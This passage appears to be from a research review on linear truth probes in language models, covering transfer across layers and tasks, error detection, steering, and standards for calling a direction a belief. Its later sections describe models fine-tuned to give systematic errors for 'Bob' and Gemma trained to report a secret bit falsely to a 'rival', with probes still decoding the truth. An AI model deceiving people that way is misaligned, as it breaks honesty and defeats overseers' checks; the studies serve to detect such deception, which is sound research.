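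This matters for the Chicago error because only a hidden state after the answer could contain the result of comparing the finished answer with the question. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues' probes also did better on hidden states from the answer itself than on those from the end of the question.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether a model's internal state after an answer helps it notice mistakes. They showed Gemma its own TriviaQA answers and asked whether each was correct. It approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break was much better than the model's stated confidence and token probabilities at predicting which ones it would reject. But the probe was predicting the model's verdicts, and most of its verdicts on these wrong answers were mistaken.

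A second prediction, whether the model's new answer will be right when it changes a wrong one, depends more directly on the facts. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence and token probabilities didn't predict which. The probe did slightly better than chance in Gemma (0.61) and better in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77, compared with 0.57 for the other measures). The probe therefore seems to detect some information about whether the model can find the right answer that is separate from its confidence. The directions for this didn't match between TriviaQA and a task about whether one sentence follows from another, although the signal for noticing errors did transfer between the two tasks.

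### Does any signal of correctness remain?

It is also unclear whether probes trained on true and false sentences track truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a truth probe trained on plain text still worked when the sentences appeared in a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. But the paper warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Marks and Tegmark's tests showed that the probability of the text can't fully explain their probes' success, but the tests didn't rule out that the probes track coherence in a broader sense.

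Bhandari and colleagues give the main reply to the recall account of answer probes. They argue that their probes with balanced labels transfer because models encode a general signal of correctness. But these probes could still be tracking confidence, because a non-linear probe could combine the appended word with the model's confidence, just as it could combine that word with answer length.

Their way of collecting answers may also have made errors easier to detect. They dropped duplicate samples, so a wrong answer that appeared once counted as much as one that appeared 20 times. Cheang and colleagues used only the model's most likely answer, which excludes many of the wrong answers that the model gives only occasionally.

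The best evidence that the probes detect more than confidence comes from Cheang and colleagues' own results. On LLaMA's associated errors, the probability of the answer did no better than chance (0.49), but the probe on the last token reached 0.69, which is well above chance for a test with 200 correct answers and 200 errors. That score may underestimate the signal, because the probe read the last layer, and Bhandari and colleagues' probes worked best in layers near the middle of the model.

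But the 0.69 could also come from the probe recognising which relation a prompt asks about. The prompts covered many relations, and the model may be right more often on some than on others. If it confuses birthplaces more often than official languages, for example, the probe could beat chance by predicting more errors on birthplace prompts. Comparing correct answers and associated errors within each relation would remove that cue. If the probe still beat chance on answers the model was equally confident in, it would be much harder to explain its success by recall or confidence alone.

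## What do transfer results show about where beliefs are encoded?

Transfer tests show at which layers a probe can detect a truth signal, and how many kinds of statement share the same form of that signal. In models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, probes can separate true from false sentences about simple facts within the first few layers. A direction learned from affirmative sentences doesn't work on negated ones until around the middle of the network. In some late layers, a probe tracks the answer the model is about to give instead of the truth. Transfer tests don't establish that a direction is a belief, because a belief also has to influence what the model does, which these tests don't measure.

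### Simple facts come early, counting and arithmetic late

Most truth-probe studies pick one layer and report results there. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on the last token at every layer of four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, using nine tasks. The last column shows where the probes began to work in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

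| Task | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | early to middle |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle |
| Counting, five cities | The same form with a longer list | late |
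| Counting for two countries, six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | late |

The probe for single facts was nearly perfect from layer 4, while the one for one-operation arithmetic still had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12. This difference makes sense if the model has to compute the sum before it can represent whether the stated result is right.

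Counting over two cities behaved like a simple fact, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. The AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to 0.8 with three, and longer lists barely lowered it further. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than the number of facts.

Transfer broke down at the same point. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on them, so the hidden states contained a usable signal that the transferred probe missed. It is less clear that they contained much signal on the hardest tasks. With one prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation arithmetic scored only 0.59.

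Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve these tasks. A low score may mean that the model never computed the answer, or that it stores the answer in a form that a linear probe at the last token can't detect. Harder statements are also longer, so length could explain some of the decline.

### Matching names before judging the sentence

In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on single affirmative facts had an AUROC of about 0 on negated facts, meaning it ranked nearly every false negated sentence above the true ones. From the middle layers onwards, a probe trained on the same affirmative sentences classified the negated ones correctly.

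The early layers probably represent whether the city and the country belong together, and later layers combine this with the word "not" to represent whether the sentence is true. Poulis and colleagues instead conclude that early probes mainly capture polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. But a probe that detected only polarity would score about 0.5 on sentences that are all negated, not 0. A signal for closely associated names fits better, as it did in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests.

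The two directions that Bürger and colleagues describe fit this reading. Their polarity-sensitive direction reverses in negated sentences, just as a signal for matching names would. At layer 7, it accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the other, general direction accounted for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more.

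On this account, a mean-difference probe trained on affirmative sentences swaps true and false on negated ones only while the polarity-sensitive direction is longer than the general truth direction. Each direction's share of the variance roughly tracks its squared length, so the shares predict that the probe will label negated sentences backwards at layer 7 and correctly by layer 16.

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 of a closely related model, which is about where the two directions are equal. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional pattern as a temporary stage of the computation. The directions of the probes for simple facts also changed sharply in the middle layers, then stayed similar across the late layers.

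There are therefore at least two answers to where a model encodes its belief about a single fact. The association between Paris and France can be read several layers before a general judgment of whether a sentence about them is true. Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment gives related evidence about token positions, since the hidden states that mattered included those over the city name and those at the end of the sentence.

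### Asking the model to judge

The prompts so far contained only the statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested prompts with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions from these prompts were almost perpendicular to those from bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy on the new prompts at certain layers, so the change in direction was not just an artifact of measuring cosine similarity.

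Asking the model to judge the statement improved transfer between tasks in the Llama models. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to the three simplest factual tasks when the prompt was a bare statement, but averaged 0.96 when the prompt included the instruction to judge. The score of the probe trained on one-operation arithmetic rose from 0.96 to 1.00. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes trained on the harder counting tasks.

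In one control, replacing the question with an irrelevant phrase of the same length, such as "Green table running bright", changed the directions less and didn't improve transfer in the same way. In another, keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" gave directions close to those for bare statements. The effect therefore seems to require both a request for a verdict and a position where the model is about to reply.

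At the end of the prompt, the hidden state may already contain the verdict that the model will write, so Marks and Tegmark avoided that position. A probe could transfer well there because arithmetic and geography questions lead to the same few replies, even if the model uses different computations to evaluate them.

### When the truth and the output differ

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models in which a probe for the truth and a probe for the output would give different results. They fine-tuned eight models of 0.4 to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. One such error was accepting sums whose first digit is one too high, and another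 was using a city's longitude to decide whether it is in the Northern hemisphere.

The probes were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe's scores match the truth, and 0 means that they match Bob's errors. Probes in the middle layers mostly matched the truth. Those in later layers were less predictable, and some matched the model's output.

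Alice's data can't show which of these a probe will do, because the model's output on her prompts is the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer that keeps at least 95% of the best layer's above-chance AUROC on Alice's prompts, a choice that requires no data from Bob. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88.

The probes were scored against two others, one trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between these two. When it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%.

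Most of the 12 datasets don't test factual recall, because five are arithmetic and others concern the sentiment of reviews or whether one sentence implies another. The models barely learned Bob's errors on the questions about capitals and authors, so the percentages for those questions are meaningless. The same method recovered 91% and 92% on the hemisphere questions, which are the best test of recall.

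The correct answer could still be decoded from the late layers in Bob's prompts. On hard questions, a probe trained on correct answers in those prompts scored 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 in Alice's prompts. So when a late-layer probe matches Bob's wrong answers, that is evidence about what the probe learned, not evidence that the layer lacks the correct answer.

Models whose errors come from their original training may behave differently. Bob's errors are a small addition to a model that already had the relevant knowledge, which may leave the earlier representation mostly intact. In a comparison that left out the largest model, the best method's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69% when Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead of a small set of added ones.

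### What would make a direction a belief?

When a probe tracks the truth even though the model says something false, the probe appears to measure what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for such a claim, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. They don't require it on every subject. Someone interpreting an unknown language would start with statements about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy.

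A high AUROC on held-out data meets only the accuracy requirement. Usable datasets contain only settled facts, so their true statements are also easy to check online and widely believed. Accuracy is also an awkward measure when a model has false beliefs. If a model firmly represents Obama as born in Chicago, a good belief probe should label "Obama was born in Chicago" true, but a test scored against the facts would count this as an error. Herrmann and Levinstein propose establishing a method on true beliefs before extending it to false ones.

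Coherence means that the readings fit together. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, its negation should read as false and a paraphrase should read as true. The method should also handle sentences joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, a method should read exactly one of "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" as true. But many features other than belief are also coherent, which is one reason CCS could find the wrong one. Probes from layers 4 to 10 fail the coherence requirement on simple negations, while probes from the middle layers pass. Haller and colleagues' results on typos and unusual word order suggest that coherence also weakens on unfamiliar wording.

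Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across subjects, and transfer tests measure it directly. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if the direction flips between two subjects, the model uses two codes. By this standard, Orgad and colleagues' metric is too generous because it counts an AUROC of 0.30 as 0.70.

How uniform a representation looks also depends on the tools available to read it. Facts and arithmetic become readable at different depths, but a single method could still work for both if a rule predicted which layer to use for each. The rule for picking the earliest informative layer partly does this, but it needs labelled data from the subject or a similar one.

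Use means that the model relies on the representation as it would rely on a belief when it produces text. Most steering experiments test only a narrow version of this. Marks and Tegmark's intervention, for example, changed whether a model labelled a sentence "TRUE" or "FALSE". Herrmann and Levinstein describe a wider test. If a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make it recommend something else.

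The result a steering test should look for also depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that is trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs too, so making its beliefs more accurate might make its answers less honest. Bob's arithmetic is a mild case, because the model probably has to work out the right sum to give one with the wrong first digit. A steering test that counts only truthful answers could therefore miss a belief that the model uses.

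Current evidence is stronger for uniformity than for use, because probes transfer across many kinds of simple statement, while most steering results concern true-or-false labels, lists of supplied answers or willingness to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time, for instance when the prompt contains new evidence.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

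In *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested how beliefs respond to new evidence. They distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations it is worth.

Their task was to predict a coin with an unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and has seen k heads in n tosses predicts heads with probability

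(k + 1)/(n + 2).

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 0.5, so the two estimates have the same content but weights of 2 and 40. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 3/5 = 0.60 and the second only to 22/43 ≈ 0.51.

To measure weight in a model, they varied the share of heads in the old evidence and in m new tosses. Let a be how strongly the final answer depends on the old share and S how strongly it depends on the new one. Then

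weight = m·a/S.

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so the weight is 16 × 4 = 64. The weight is the same whether the prompt lists the 64 tosses or only states the totals.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested nine open-weight language models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The weight that five of the six largest models gave to 64 tosses depended on the question asked, although the ideal value is always 64.

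| Model | Expected heads in 100 tosses: list | Expected heads in 100 tosses: totals | Chance that the next toss is heads: list | Chance that the next toss is heads: totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned in writing first and wrote out the counts, their weights were 58 to 67 in both formats. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats weights near 64, though Opus always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

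Li, Wu and colleagues propose that the models store an answer without a count of the evidence for it, and work out how much evidence there is by looking back at the text. To test this with steering, they took the mean difference between records with 75% and 25% heads and added it once, at the last few positions of a record. The models then made predictions as if they had seen a different record.

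After sixteen new tosses, Llama 3.1 8B kept at most 12% of the steered change and Qwen3-8B at most 24%, while each kept over 40% of a difference that came from real records. A neutral passage of the same length removed none of the steered change, so the new tosses caused the drop. But Qwen3.8-27B kept 40% of the steered change when the vector covered 16 positions, compared with 29% for real records. It differs from the other two models in both size and architecture, so the cause of its different result is unclear.

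Researchers usually add the steering vector at every position, and new evidence then doesn't erase it. This agrees with Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which steering changes the model's prior odds and examples in the prompt add evidence. Neither form of steering reliably creates a belief that behaves like one based on observations.

Steering also had a narrow effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector changed which toss the model predicted next but moved its stated estimate by at most 0.005. A researcher who looked only at the next-token probabilities would have concluded that the model's belief about the coin had changed. The coin task relies on evidence in the prompt, whereas recalled facts come from the weights, so a steered answer to a factual question might be more or less durable than the steered belief about the coin.

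### What each test can and cannot establish

If a probe transfers to a new dataset, that dataset and the training data share some linearly readable information at that layer. Transfer doesn't prove that the model uses the probe's direction. Ying and colleagues found a general direction that separated true from false in every kind of data they tried, yet steering along it made answers to factual questions slightly worse. They suggest that it may be a sum of narrower directions, with only the narrower ones affecting the output.

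In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in more detail for the TTPD probe, which Bürger and colleagues had shown to work across topics and negation. Using a sparse autoencoder, they split the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B into features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

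The gap was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other. Some gap is expected, because they picked the shared features partly for their effect on the output. The probe's direction as a whole does affect the model, but they found that many of the features such a probe relies on contribute little to the model's output.

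The mismatch between what probes can read and what affects a model's output also occurs outside language. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens for the objects changed the prediction, even though probes found little information about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction.

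A probe that fails to transfer can't be used unchanged on the new data, but the model may still use a shared code for both datasets. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example. Each prompt stated a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewarded Gemma 2 9B for reporting it truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. That means it ranked almost every pair of examples in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.994. The information was still there, although the low AUROC might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth.

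But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 at the same layer. Because its training data included labelled rival conversations, this score could reflect a sum of two separate codes. A probe trained only on allies also scored 1.000 on rivals at earlier layers, which is better evidence for a shared code.

At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had probably learned the required answer, which is the same as the true bit for allies and its opposite for rivals. On rivals, its AUROC for the required answer is therefore 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. The model could copy the bit from the prompt, so this isn't factual recall, but the ambiguity is the same as with Alice and Bob.

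Jayabahu also shows that retraining a probe can make it appear to fail. With one system prompt, a new probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.080 on rival conversations, while a probe carried over from a different system prompt scored 0.986 on the same examples. Both probes scored perfectly on ally conversations. Someone who retrained the probe for every prompt would have wrongly attributed the low score to a change in the model rather than the probe.

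If steering fails, that particular change at that layer and strength did not have the intended effect. The model may still contain the information and even use it. In the coin experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave a list of 64 tosses a weight of 17 when it continued the sequence. Li, Wu and colleagues computed the difference between the hidden states for long and short lists and added it to the hidden state for a short list, but the weight stayed between 3 and 5. The number of past tosses clearly influences this model, so the information isn't missing, but the vector didn't contain it in a form that later layers could use.

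Mallen and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in their quirky models. Reflecting hidden states across a probe's direction had little effect on the output when done in the middle layers, where probes transferred best. They suspect the models cope badly with altered states because small disturbances build up over the remaining layers.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that steering towards a different answer changed none of 400 answers. This steering was meant to confirm that the method worked, so the paper calls the result uninterpretable and draws no conclusion about whether the model uses the direction.

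### Are there several notions of truth?

The opposing view is that transfer fails because models encode several notions of truth. The best support comes from Azizian and colleagues, who found that no weighted sum of six probes matched a probe trained on the seventh dataset. Orgad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from how their datasets fell into groups.

Two studies suggest that the form of the truthfulness signal depends on what the model knows. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model knows the answer, and comes from patterns within the answer when it doesn't. The first kind of signal is more common for well-known entities. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that in small models, when the model can't produce a larger share of the facts, a single direction captures less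 of what a full linear probe can detect.

This could explain why probes trained on popular subjects do worse on obscure ones. Bhandari and colleagues' probe for Gemma needed more directions to keep its accuracy on PopQA than on HaluEval, as we would expect if rare entities depend on a different signal. However, unfamiliar names and a different mix of errors would also make the signal look different, even if the model represented truth in only one way.

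A model can also have both a shared truth direction and several narrower ones, as Ying and colleagues argue. In small models trained on artificial data, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a truth direction independent of particular words emerged later in training than one tied to them, so a model may have both kinds. If models had only separate notions of truth, it would be hard to explain why probes transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, but a single notion is hard to reconcile with Azizian and colleagues' failed combinations.

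According to Herrmann and Levinstein, a model that tracked truth separately in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. A probe trained on geography would then reveal little about what the model believes about medicine, and researchers would need questions with known answers in each new subject before they could read the model's beliefs about it.
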